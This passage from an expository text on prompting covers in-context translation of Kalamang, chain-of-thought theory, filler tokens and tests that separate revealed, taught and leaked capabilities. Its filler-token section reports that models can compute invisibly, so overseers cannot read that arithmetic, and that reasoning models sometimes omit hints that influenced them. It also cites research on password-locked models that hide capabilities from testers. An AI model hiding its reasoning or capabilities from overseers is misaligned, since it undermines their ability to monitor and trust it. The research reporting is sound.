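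De Wynter counts a task as learned only if accuracy holds up when the test items come from a different distribution than the examples, for instance when the test mazes are larger. This standard is stricter than the one in the usual mathematical theory of learning, which draws both from the same distribution. The models learned weakly by this standard. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, and it fell more than three times as steeply with chain-of-thought prompts as with examples alone. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and don't include reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but to have some of the same weaknesses.

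### A grammar book in the prompt

Translating into an unfamiliar language requires learning much more than a new pair of labels. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, so a model can't have learned much of it in training. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a word list, paired sentences and material from a linguist's 500-page Kalamang grammar in the prompt, and asked them to translate.

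They scored the results with chrF, which compares short runs of characters in a translation with those in a reference translation and gives a score from 0 to 100. According to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), they reached 45.8 from English into Kalamang. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the entire book, later reached 59.1. That paper describes 59.1 as better than human, but Petty, Goe and Linzen write in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) that models in both studies fell short of a person who worked from the same materials. The human comparison is unreliable because it rests on one person, who may have learned from the test sentences along the way and later rated both the model's translations and their own.

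The book mixes explanations with more than a thousand translated sentences, so a good score doesn't show which of them the model used. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two. They gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored 100 test sentences in each direction with chrF++, a version of chrF that also compares words and pairs of words:

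| Text in the prompt | Length (tokens) | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Example sentences and word pairs from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five retrieved examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples did better than the explanations in both directions, with less than a quarter of the text. Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and lowered the score for translation into English by 0.3. The 3.6-point gain may not come from grammar. When Aycock and colleagues put the same example sentences into a tidier format with a gloss for each word, the score into Kalamang rose to 33.7, which is 0.7 below the score with the whole book.

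The explanations by themselves still doubled the score, from 11.0 to 22.6. They contain many Kalamang words, and Aycock and colleagues found that the scores closely followed the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. Their regression included no separate measure of how much grammar each prompt explained, and a longer extract usually has more vocabulary and more grammar. The regression therefore shows that vocabulary is enough to account for the scores, but it can't rule out a small contribution from grammar.

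The scoring also gives grammar little weight. One sentence in the book begins *bal se sorat na*, "the dog ate the fish". *Bal* means "dog", *sor* means "fish", *na* means "consume", and the ending *-at* marks the fish as the thing eaten. A model with a word list could translate this without understanding the ending, because dogs eat fish more often than fish eat dogs. A translation into the language that left out *-at* would lose only a few matching characters. Testing whether a model had learned the rule would require sentences such as "the fish ate the dog", with no credit for translations that swapped the two animals.

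Removing the examples may also have made the explanations harder to use. The grammar was written for linguists, who expect example sentences with each point, and not as a course for learners. The low score for explanations alone is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do with a textbook that explained each rule in full.

The retrieved examples, which also came from the book, gave the best score for translation into Kalamang with only 800 tokens. For each word of the test sentence, software picked the five example sentences that matched it most closely, so the prompt usually held more than five in total. When the model received the whole collection of sentences in the same plain format, it scored 26.6, 12.3 points lower, although that collection included every retrieved sentence. The model was poor at finding the relevant sentences itself, and retrieval did this for it.

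Aycock and colleagues also tested tasks where grammar might help more, including one where the model had to label the parts of each Kalamang word with their meaning and function. The model reached 46.1% accuracy when given the book's examples and a list of the language's general features, such as its word order. It reached 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book, and only 21.0% with the explanations alone, even though this task was about grammar. The test contained only 447 words, so the gap between the top two scores amounts to a handful of labels.

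### Newer models and worked-through rules

Two studies from 2026 tested similar material on models that reason before they translate. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, to reason about dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. Kalamang was not among the training languages. With all the material in the prompt, training raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6 chrF, so the same text helped more after training on other languages.

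They then trained and tested versions that each lacked one part of the material. Leaving out the dictionary lowered the score for translating into Kalamang by 8.4 points, compared with 7.3 for the example sentences and only 1.5 for the grammar. Reasoning about the prompt had not made the grammar much more useful. But each prompt included only two passages from the grammar, and software chose them by matching strings of characters, which can select a passage that explains the wrong rule.

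Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations instead lowered scores on some languages. On Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which were in the training set, the base model averaged 16.5 with the full material, compared with 4.4 for the fine-tuned version and 24.8 for the version trained by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model the training languages but weakened its ability to use the prompt.

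Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, asked whether models fail because they can't use grammar rules or because they can't work out how the rules apply. The models translated Xibe, spoken in China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal, into English. One prompt gave a dictionary and a list of the rules relevant to the sentence. The other went through the sentence phrase by phrase, stated each rule where it applied, and left blanks for the model to fill in with meanings.

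The second prompt helped almost every model. Another language model graded the translations from 0 to 100, and the score of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, rose from 43.2 to 65.1 on Chintang and from 59.7 to 63.3 on Xibe. The second prompt contains more linguistic information than the first, although Pei and colleagues regard the information as the same. It includes human annotators' analysis of which words belong together and in what role. So the experiment shows that models can use grammar after somebody else has done much of the work of applying it.

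They also trained models to write the analysis themselves. The models soon reproduced its layout but filled it with errors. On Chintang, Qwen3-8B scored 24.4 with the list of rules, 45.6 with the prepared analysis and 26.4 after learning to write its own. The difficulty for these small models seems to be applying a general rule to a particular sentence.

### Rules without any examples

GPT-5 can translate from rules alone if there are few enough of them. Petty and colleagues invented pairs of languages, gave the model a grammar that covered both, and asked it to translate from one into the other. There were no example sentences, and the words had never existed before, so nothing about them could come from training. The rules have two matching halves, as in this fragment of English and Japanese that the researchers use as an illustration:

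| Part | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | noun phrase, verb phrase | noun phrase, verb phrase |
| Verb phrase | verb, noun phrase | noun phrase, verb |
| Noun phrase | I | watashi wa |
| Noun phrase | the box | hako wo |
| Verb | open | akemasu |

To translate "I open the box" into Japanese, one splits it into "I" and "open the box", moves the verb to the end of the second part, and replaces the English words with Japanese ones, which gives *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*.

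A translation counted only if it matched the correct one exactly, which is a stricter test than chrF. GPT-5 was almost always right with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language would need, and more gradually as the sentences grew longer. Accuracy was almost the same whether the target language put its verbs in the middle or at the end. GPT-5 therefore applied the rules for word order, since a translation with its words in the wrong order would have been marked wrong.

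Its most frequent errors were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. These errors look more like losing track of a long list than misunderstanding a rule. When the target language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, GPT-5 got nothing right at any grammar size, even though the grammatical rules were of the same kind as in the other tests.

Petty and colleagues present their results as evidence against the conclusion of Aycock and colleagues that models make no effective use of grammatical explanations in translation. The results refute the general claim that a model needs example sentences to translate an unseen language, but they don't show that GPT-5 would get much from the explanations in the Kalamang book. The invented grammars are exact and complete, and they match each word to a single word in the other language, while a linguist's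 prose contains exceptions and leaves much for the reader to work out. The studies also used different models, and Gemini 1.5 Flash is considerably older and weaker than GPT-5. Accuracy fell as the grammars grew, which suggests that a full description of a real language would still have been too much for GPT-5, though newer models may handle larger grammars.

### When examples lower the score

Extra examples also lowered scores in some of the Kalamang experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 13.6 when translating into Kalamang with the word list in its prompt. When Aycock and colleagues added the book's example sentences, its score fell to 6.8, even though the longer prompt contained everything in the shorter one and still fitted the context window. With five retrieved examples per word, the model scored 15.0, so it could benefit from these sentences when there were few of them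 and all were relevant.

Added text can also interfere with what a model already knows. Gemini 1.5 Flash had learned some Guarani, a language of Paraguay, and scored 26.6 when translating into it without any help. A grammar book lowered the score to 22.2, and the book's explanations alone lowered it to 19.3. The book's examples alone lowered it by less than a point, while retrieved examples raised it to 29.2. The retrieved examples came from the same collection as the test sentences, so they were probably more similar to the test sentences than the book's examples were.

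A score can fall partly because of how responses are graded. Llama's score for translating Guarani into English fell from 23.6 to 11.8 when the prompt included the book's examples. Aycock and colleagues scored only the first line of each response, and Llama often put its translation further down when the prompt included material from the book. The drop therefore overstates how much worse the translations were.

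Examples with written reasoning can also lower accuracy. De Wynter changed how the examples for GPT-4o were selected, ordered or labelled. In every variation, including one that used the same examples in a different order, accuracy with chain-of-thought prompts fell as the number of examples increased.

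## Chain-of-thought prefixes and room for computation

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt can make a model succeed at a task it would otherwise fail, even though the sentence contains no facts about the task, no procedure for it and no solved examples. It helps because it gets the model to write intermediate results before its answer. The software feeds each token back into the model, so later tokens can build on those results.

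### Six swaps, at once and step by step

Five books stand on a shelf in the order A B C D E. Someone swaps the books in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, 1 and 5, 3 and 4, 2 and 5, and finally 1 and 3. It is hard to say at once where each book ends up, but easy with a pencil:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
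| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 2 and 5 | E B D A C |
| 1 and 3 | D B E A C |

Each row requires only the row above it and one swap.

A transformer that answers immediately has to work out D B E A C from the list of swaps within its fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps instead of applying them one by one, so that six swaps become three larger rearrangements, then two, then one. This takes three rounds for six swaps, ten for 1,000 and twenty for a million. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so any given model using this method would run out of layers on a long enough list.

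Suppose the model writes the order after every swap instead. The result from its last layer becomes a token, which enters the first layer on the next run. If the model has L layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest chain of computations that each depend on the one before grows from L to about L(T + 1). If a model with 60 layers writes six orders of five letters, one token per letter, then T is 30 and the chain grows from 60 to 60 × 31 = 1,860.

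With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 16, bits of information back to the first layer. Those few bits are more than enough for one letter of the new order, so chain of thought works well when the intermediate results are short enough to write down.

### What transformers can compute with written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much the written tokens add. Let n be the length of the input, t(n) the number of tokens a transformer may write before it answers, and CoT(t(n)) the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can then solve at every input length. They proved that

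TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) operations. The proof has the transformer carry out one operation per written token. SPACE(t(n) + log n) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory, so a transformer that writes few tokens can't solve problems that need a lot of memory. A second upper bound limits the running time. Together with earlier results for transformers that answer immediately, these bounds give four cases:

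| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most L, the problems that need only about log n memory |
| About n | At least every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

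Five books have 5! = 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track their order through any list of swaps by reading the swaps one at a time. A transformer can therefore do the same if it writes about n tokens for a list of n swaps before answering. A transformer that answers immediately can't do this for lists of every length unless the circuit class TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two differ, but nobody has proved it.

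For their positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each attention head divides its attention evenly among some positions and ignores the rest, that a position can attend only to earlier positions and not to itself, and that each layer can normalise a chosen part of its input. They also let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. The limits on what transformers can do hold even without the assumptions about attention and normalisation. Like most theorems about what prompts can do, the positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

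*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead studies transformers that round every number to a fixed number of bits, which is closer to how real hardware works. With this restriction, transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. They can't even tell whether an arbitrarily long string has an even number of ones. With T written steps, a transformer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can compute, because it can write the value of one gate per step. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark each token's position. It allows different weights for each input length, and the size of the vectors must grow with the logarithm of that length.

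In both theories, a very short chain adds little or nothing. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues explain this by counting the possible chains. A chain of ten yes-or-no steps has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the consistent one. With only about log n steps, the number of outcomes grows at most polynomially in n, so the circuit stays reasonably small and its depth stays fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still places essentially all transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

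Zhiyuan Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out each partial result solved the task. The written results also give a model more to learn from during training, so the researchers added a control in which models learned to predict the partial results but never received them back as input. These models still did badly. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, models trained this way did well on moderately long inputs even with few layers.

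The theorems don't explain why a language model with dozens of layers would fail to combine six swaps, which takes only three rounds. More likely, training never produced weights that combine swaps in parallel, whereas going through them one at a time resembles many worked solutions in the training text. Written steps may therefore help in practice even on problems well within the theorems' limits.

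### From worked examples to one sentence

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 because language models were bad at simple math word problems. They gave the model a few solved examples that included the steps as well as the answers. For a question about a baker who has 24 rolls, sells 9 and bakes 12 more, the example would show that 24 − 9 = 15 and 15 + 12 = 27, then give the answer, 27. The method worked only in sufficiently large models, and someone had to write new examples for each kind of task.

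In the same year, Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with "Let's think step by step". This sentence raised scores on many benchmarks, though often by less than examples written for the task. One would expect this result if worked examples help both by demonstrating a method and by getting the model to write before it answers, while the sentence only gets it to write first.

Two other findings from 2022, both cited by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, help separate these effects. Examples with incorrect reasoning steps also improved accuracy, so the examples did not have to teach a correct method. But when Jason Wei and colleagues had a model write only dots, one for each token needed to solve the problem, it did no better than when it answered directly. The findings are compatible because a model shown faulty steps can still write correct ones for the new question, and those steps can record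 partial results, which dots can't.

In Sprague and colleagues' meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks, cited in *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, chain-of-thought prompts produced large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and much smaller gains or even losses elsewhere. Mathematics and logic problems have intermediate results that are worth writing down. A question about a country's capital mostly requires one fact, and a model that doesn't have that fact won't find it by reasoning.

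Even on suitable tasks, chain-of-thought prompts can fail. In a 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues, described in the same survey, chain-of-thought examples helped models plan how to stack blocks only when the examples closely resembled the test problems. The gains quickly shrank on problems more complex than the examples. De Wynter's results with strings and mazes showed a similar weakness. In theory, longer chains should let a transformer handle longer problems, so the models probably failed because they had not learned to continue the method correctly.

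### Models that reason without a cue

Testers usually measure the effect of a chain-of-thought cue by comparing scores with and without it. In 2022, models usually answered immediately without the cue, so the difference measured the value of written reasoning. Developers have since trained models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that modern instruction-tuned models consistently write out steps even without a cue. Because both runs then contain written reasoning, the difference can fall to zero even though the reasoning helps as much as before. To measure its value now, a tester would have to make the model answer immediately in one run, which some interfaces no longer allow.

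The cue may also hurt performance. The same paper compares Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematical reasoning, with a general-purpose Llama model, and suggests that explicit instructions on how to reason can conflict with the patterns a specialised model has learned. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites research in which a chain-of-thought prompt significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on tasks from cognitive psychology, and lowered other models' performance by less.

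Developers moved reasoning from the prompt into training over several years. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) traces the idea back to Galactica, a scientific language model from 2022 that wrote its reasoning between special markers. OpenAI's o1-preview followed in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. DeepSeek's training rewarded answers that put the reasoning in a separate, marked section.

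When a model sets its own reasoning time, how long it reasons matters more than whether anyone asked it to reason. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* describes asking GPT-5 to count references. In one conversation, it reasoned for less than five seconds and answered 77, which was wrong. In a new conversation, it reasoned for about 400 seconds and gave the right number. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that such a model can vary between runs in how long it reasons as well as in which tokens it chooses.

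### A switch in the system prompt

A line of ordinary text in the system prompt turns reasoning on or off in NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron models, with no change to the weights. With "detailed thinking on", the model writes a long chain of thought before its answer. With "detailed thinking off", it replies as an ordinary chat model would.

The phrase works because NVIDIA trained the models to respond to it. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) explains that the developers built pairs of answers to the same question. One answer, usually from DeepSeek-R1, contained reasoning and came with the "on" phrase. The other came from a model that doesn't write long reasoning and had the "off" phrase. About 3.9 million of the 33 million training samples were labelled as reasoning samples. In the Bayesian terms used earlier, this training makes the phrase extremely strong evidence about which kind of answer follows. The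 same words would not reliably have this effect on a model without that training.

Turning reasoning on also requires changing other settings. NVIDIA's *Passing System Prompts for Advanced Reasoning*, part of a guide to evaluating models, tells testers to use a temperature of 0.6 when reasoning is on and to raise the limit on output tokens. If a model needs 3,000 tokens to reach the right answer but the software stops it at 2,048, the limit in NVIDIA's sample settings, the grader marks it wrong. Comparing "on" with "off" at the same token limit could therefore understate what reasoning adds.

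### Counting letters

A system prompt can also ask for written steps on one narrow kind of task. Before Claude 4, the system prompt in Anthropic's chat application told Claude to think step by step when asked to count words, letters or characters, and to number each one and answer only after it had finished counting.

Counting letters is hard for a language model partly because the tokenizer hides them. The word "bookkeeper" may reach the model as one or two tokens, and nothing in a token's number shows its spelling. The model has to have learned the spelling in training, then keep count without writing anything down. The instruction makes it produce something like this:

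b 1, o 2, o 3, k 4, k 5, e 6, e 7, p 8, e 9, r 10

Each letter is now visible in the text, and the last number is the length of the word. To count the letter e, the model only has to find three entries in a list. The instruction doesn't include the spelling of any word, so it can help only if Claude's weights already contain the spelling.

The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 no longer included the instruction, possibly because Anthropic had trained the model to count this way without it. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the published prompts apply to the Claude website and mobile apps but not to the developer API. While the instruction was in use, someone who tested letter counting through the API would have tested the same model that app users had, but in a different configuration.

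### The "think" tool

In March 2025, Anthropic tried giving Claude a "think" tool, which takes a piece of text and adds it to a log. The tool retrieves no information and changes nothing, and Willison (2025) remarks in *The "think" tool* that it "does nothing at all". Its only effect is to have Claude write down reasoning between other tool calls, for example after reading a customer's booking and before changing it.

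Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and must follow a company's policies. One condition added a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. The table below gives Anthropic's figures for the share of airline tasks that Claude solved on a single attempt and the chance that it would solve a task on every one of several attempts.

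| Configuration | One attempt | All of three | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, no extended thinking | 33.2% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| "Think" tool alone | 40.4% | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Extended thinking alone | 41.2% | 23.2% | 16.0% |
| "Think" tool with added prompt | 58.4% | 38.4% | 34.0% |

The tool alone raised Claude's single-attempt success rate by 7.2 points but did not change the share of tasks that Claude solved five times out of five. Adding the prompt raised the first figure by another 18.0 points and the second by 24.0. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the text about how to use the tool. No run used the prompt without the tool, so the prompt might have helped just as much on its own, as a written procedure. Extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode, was also tested without the prompt, so comparing its 41.2% with the 58.4% for the tool and prompt together is not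 a fair test of the tool against extended thinking.

These scores are all consistent with 50 tasks tried five times each, so the 7.2-point difference may be only 18 runs out of 250. Anthropic doesn't explain why the figures in its text, 57.0% for the tool with the prompt and 37.0% for the baseline, differ slightly from those in its table, but the improvement over the baseline is large in both.

In the retail part of the benchmark, where the policies are simpler, the tool with no added prompt raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic has since added a note recommending extended thinking over the tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved.

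### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Written reasoning gives a model a record of partial results and extra positions at which to compute. Filler tokens are irrelevant text placed between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. They provide only the extra positions. Because the filler is the same for every question, it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, so the longest chain of dependent computations stays about as long as the number of layers. However, the model can do more computation in parallel.

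For several years, filler seemed useless to ordinary language models. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. They warned against assuming the same of larger models, and showed that small transformers can learn to use filler if their training includes suitable problems. Others have also trained models to use extra tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes "pause" tokens that give a model time to compute, and introduces a chain of thought made of abstract tokens that people can't read.

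Around the turn of 2026, Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that newer models benefit from filler without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites his finding that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that require chaining three facts rose from 18% to 34% when 300 counting tokens came before the answer. Repeating the question also helped. A repeated question is more than filler, because every word in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first, while words in the first copy can't attend to those that follow them.

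Brauer and colleagues ran similar tests on open models, whose internal computations they could inspect. In a typical question, the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80) without writing anything down. In another kind of question, it had to work through linked equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, which give da = 81 and 3da − 79 = 164.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
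|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a known fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two known facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Add two known facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Find the last letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Solve linked equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve linked equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, and scrambled sequences less well. Filler before the question didn't help on these tasks, presumably because positions before the question can't attend to it. Padding in a system prompt is therefore unlikely to have the same effect.

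Brauer and colleagues then looked at what the model computed at the dots. They converted the vectors from each layer into tokens, as if those vectors had come from the last layer. When the model added two facts, the vectors at the first few dots tended to encode one number and those at later dots the other. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer if the model got the answer right. In wrong answers, the two numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

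To check that the model uses the information stored at the dots, the researchers copied the vectors there from one question into another. For example, the first question might be "the age at which Mozart died plus 93", which is 35 + 93 = 128, and the second might add 93 to a different fact. With 100 dots, copying the second question's vectors into the first moved the second question's answer from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both questions, so the change must have come from what the model had computed at the dots.

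Not every gain from filler has this explanation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 points, but the results varied widely. With Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication, the kinds of filler that did the most harm without solved examples worked best after ten examples. In one test on the same task, the gain persisted even when the researchers prevented the filler from attending to any earlier text, so the model can't have been working on the question at those positions. Perhaps the filler changed how attention was spread, or moved the answer to a more favourable position.

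Filler can also change the kind of response a model gives. Qwen3.5-397B solved about 91% of the multiplication problems after ten examples. With lists of animals or fruits as filler, its accuracy fell to nearly zero because it wrote long outputs instead of following the short answer format.

Testing a model "without reasoning" is ambiguous unless the tester also specifies what, if anything, comes between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3 scored either 31% or 61% on the linked equations depending on this, with no visible steps in either case. The results also matter to people who supervise models by reading their chains of thought, because they can't see the arithmetic behind an answer in a row of dots. Written reasoning can be incomplete too. Brauer and colleagues cite work in which reasoning models often failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers.

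Computation that a model doesn't write out can sometimes be detected. Brauer and colleagues recovered between 82% and 94% of the intermediate values from the models' internal vectors, using a procedure that had no access to the right answers. But they chose tasks with clear intermediate values, and a less orderly computation might be much harder to read.

Filler also can't replace written steps when a problem needs a long chain of dependent results. On the linked equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with or without dots, but the dots spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in its layers just before the model wrote it. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that filler could not match an ordinary chain of thought. On a long enough list of swaps, the model would still have to write down the order of the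 books along the way, because more dots would give it more room in each layer but no additional layers.

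## Telling a revealed capability from a taught one and from a leaked answer

Suppose a model has to calculate how far a steel beam bends. One end of the beam is fixed to a wall, and the other end, 2 m away, carries a load F of 1,200 N. The stiffness of the steel, E, is 200 GPa, and the shape of the beam's cross-section gives a number I of 4 × 10⁻⁶ m⁴. The correct calculation is

deflection = F L³ / (3 E I) = (1,200 × 2³) / (3 × 200 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.004 m

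or 4 mm. The model gets this wrong when it receives the problem alone, and a tester then tries three additions to the prompt. Each of them produces the right answer, but for a different reason:

- "Work carefully" contains nothing about beams. The weights must already have supported the calculation, so the prompt revealed an ability.
- The formula F L³ / (3 E I) may be something the model could neither recall nor work out. In that case the prompt taught it something the weights lacked, for as long as the formula stays in the context.
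- A solved copy of the same problem contains "4 mm". The model may simply have copied it, so the prompt leaked the answer.

The pass rate on the original tasks rises by the same amount in all three cases, so identifying a leaked answer requires new tasks of the same kind, whose answers the added text does not contain. A leaked answer raises the score on the original tasks but not on the new ones. A revealed or taught ability raises both scores. The ability counts as revealed if some text without information about the task would have been enough to raise them.

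The kind of text in a prompt isn't enough to tell whether it revealed a capability, taught one or leaked an answer. A formula may only remind a model of something it learned in training, and a solved copy of the problem may teach the method as well as give the answer. One prompt can also do more than one of these. On CL-bench, the documentation gave GPT-5.1 facts it lacked, and asking it to list all the requirements first then revealed that it could satisfy more of them.

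### Having an ability and showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal definition that fits this distinction. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs, and it possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not.

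One reasonable prompt that works proves that a model has an ability, but failed prompts can't prove that no prompt would work, as with the elicitation gap. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a tester if a prompt that elicits it exists but the tester doesn't know that prompt.

Ordinary test questions can also hide an ability by demanding more than that ability, such as interpreting a question about language itself. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) studied this problem in 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures the effect for grammar by subtracting a model's accuracy when asked about grammar from its accuracy on a direct test of implicit knowledge. The gap was positive even in base models, so later training cannot be its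 only cause. It appeared mainly in languages with plenty of training text, which makes sense because a model has to know the grammar before a question can hide that knowledge.

### Changing the text and the problem

If the model still gives 4 mm in a control without the added text, the text wasn't needed. If it fails, as GPT-5.1 nearly always did on CL-bench, the text may have revealed the capability, taught it, or leaked the answer. Repeating the control makes it more informative. A model that gives the right deflection in 3 of 100 attempts without the formula probably has the ability but uses it unreliably, because it is unlikely to produce the exact number by chance. No successes in 100 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

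Comparing a prompt with irrelevant text of equal length shows whether the prompt's content matters. If a paragraph about gardening helps as much as the formula, the model learned nothing from the formula. By this test, the dots that helped DeepSeek V3 solve linked equations revealed an ability, since dots contain no algebra. The opposite result is harder to interpret, because "Work carefully" may help when an equally short phrase about gardening doesn't, even though neither phrase contains any engineering.

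The tester can also alter the document so that the right answer changes. Replacing the 3 in the formula with a 4 changes the deflection from 4 mm to 3 mm. A model that answers 3 mm is calculating from the prompt, and one that still answers 4 mm is using a formula from its weights. The prompt has to make clear that the altered formula applies, perhaps by setting the problem in an invented world. Otherwise, a model that has learned the real formula may treat the change as a misprint and correct it. An answer of 3 mm doesn't prove that the model lacked the real formula, because it could have learned it and still followed instructions. The flipped-label experiments with film reviews have the same ambiguity.

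The most direct check for copying is to test the model on new instances of the problem. If only the beam's length changes, from 2 m to 3 m, the deflection rises from 4 mm to 13.5 mm. A model that still answers 4 mm after seeing the solved copy has learned nothing it can use. A model that answers 13.5 mm either extracted a method from the copy or already had one. It might only have put the new length into a template, so a harder variant would give the deflection and ask for the load.

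An audit can find some leaks by searching the prompt for the answer, near copies of the problem and constants that appear only in the solution, much as SkillsBench did with its skills. A string search for "4 mm" will miss "four millimetres" or "2.4 mm more than 1.6 mm", so it also helps to give a capable model the added text without the question and see how often it produces the answer. This is the reverse of the context-free control, and a high score means that the added text left little of the problem to solve.

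| Test | Revealed | Taught | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the text, many attempts | Occasional successes likely | Failure | Failure |
| Replace it with irrelevant text | Gain may remain | Gain disappears | Gain disappears |
| Alter the formula or solution | Answer may stay at 4 mm | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Keep the text, change the beam | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
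| Train on a few other beams, no added text | Large gain likely | Small gain likely | Tells little about the leak |

No single test in the table separates all three. Trying new instances first and then altering the formula would cover most practical cases, because the new instances expose copying and the altered formula shows where the method comes from.

### Light fine-tuning

The table's last test changes the model's weights, but only slightly. The tester trains a copy of the model on a few solved beam problems and then gives it new ones without the formula. If three examples are enough for the model to solve the new problems, it probably had most of what it needed already, but if it takes thousands, the training probably taught it the method.

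What counts as "a few" depends on the task, so it helps to have a control model for comparison. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes models that had been trained to stop modelling stories with a plot twist. When trained on such stories again, they learned from far fewer samples than a control model and ended with a lower loss. Their weights had evidently kept something of the ability after it disappeared from their behaviour.

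Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the count of examples with a count of bits. Before the model trains on an example, they record its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives the right answer. A probability of 1/32 costs 5 bits and a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. The excess description length (EDL) then adds up how much worse the model did along the way than it does at the end:

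EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

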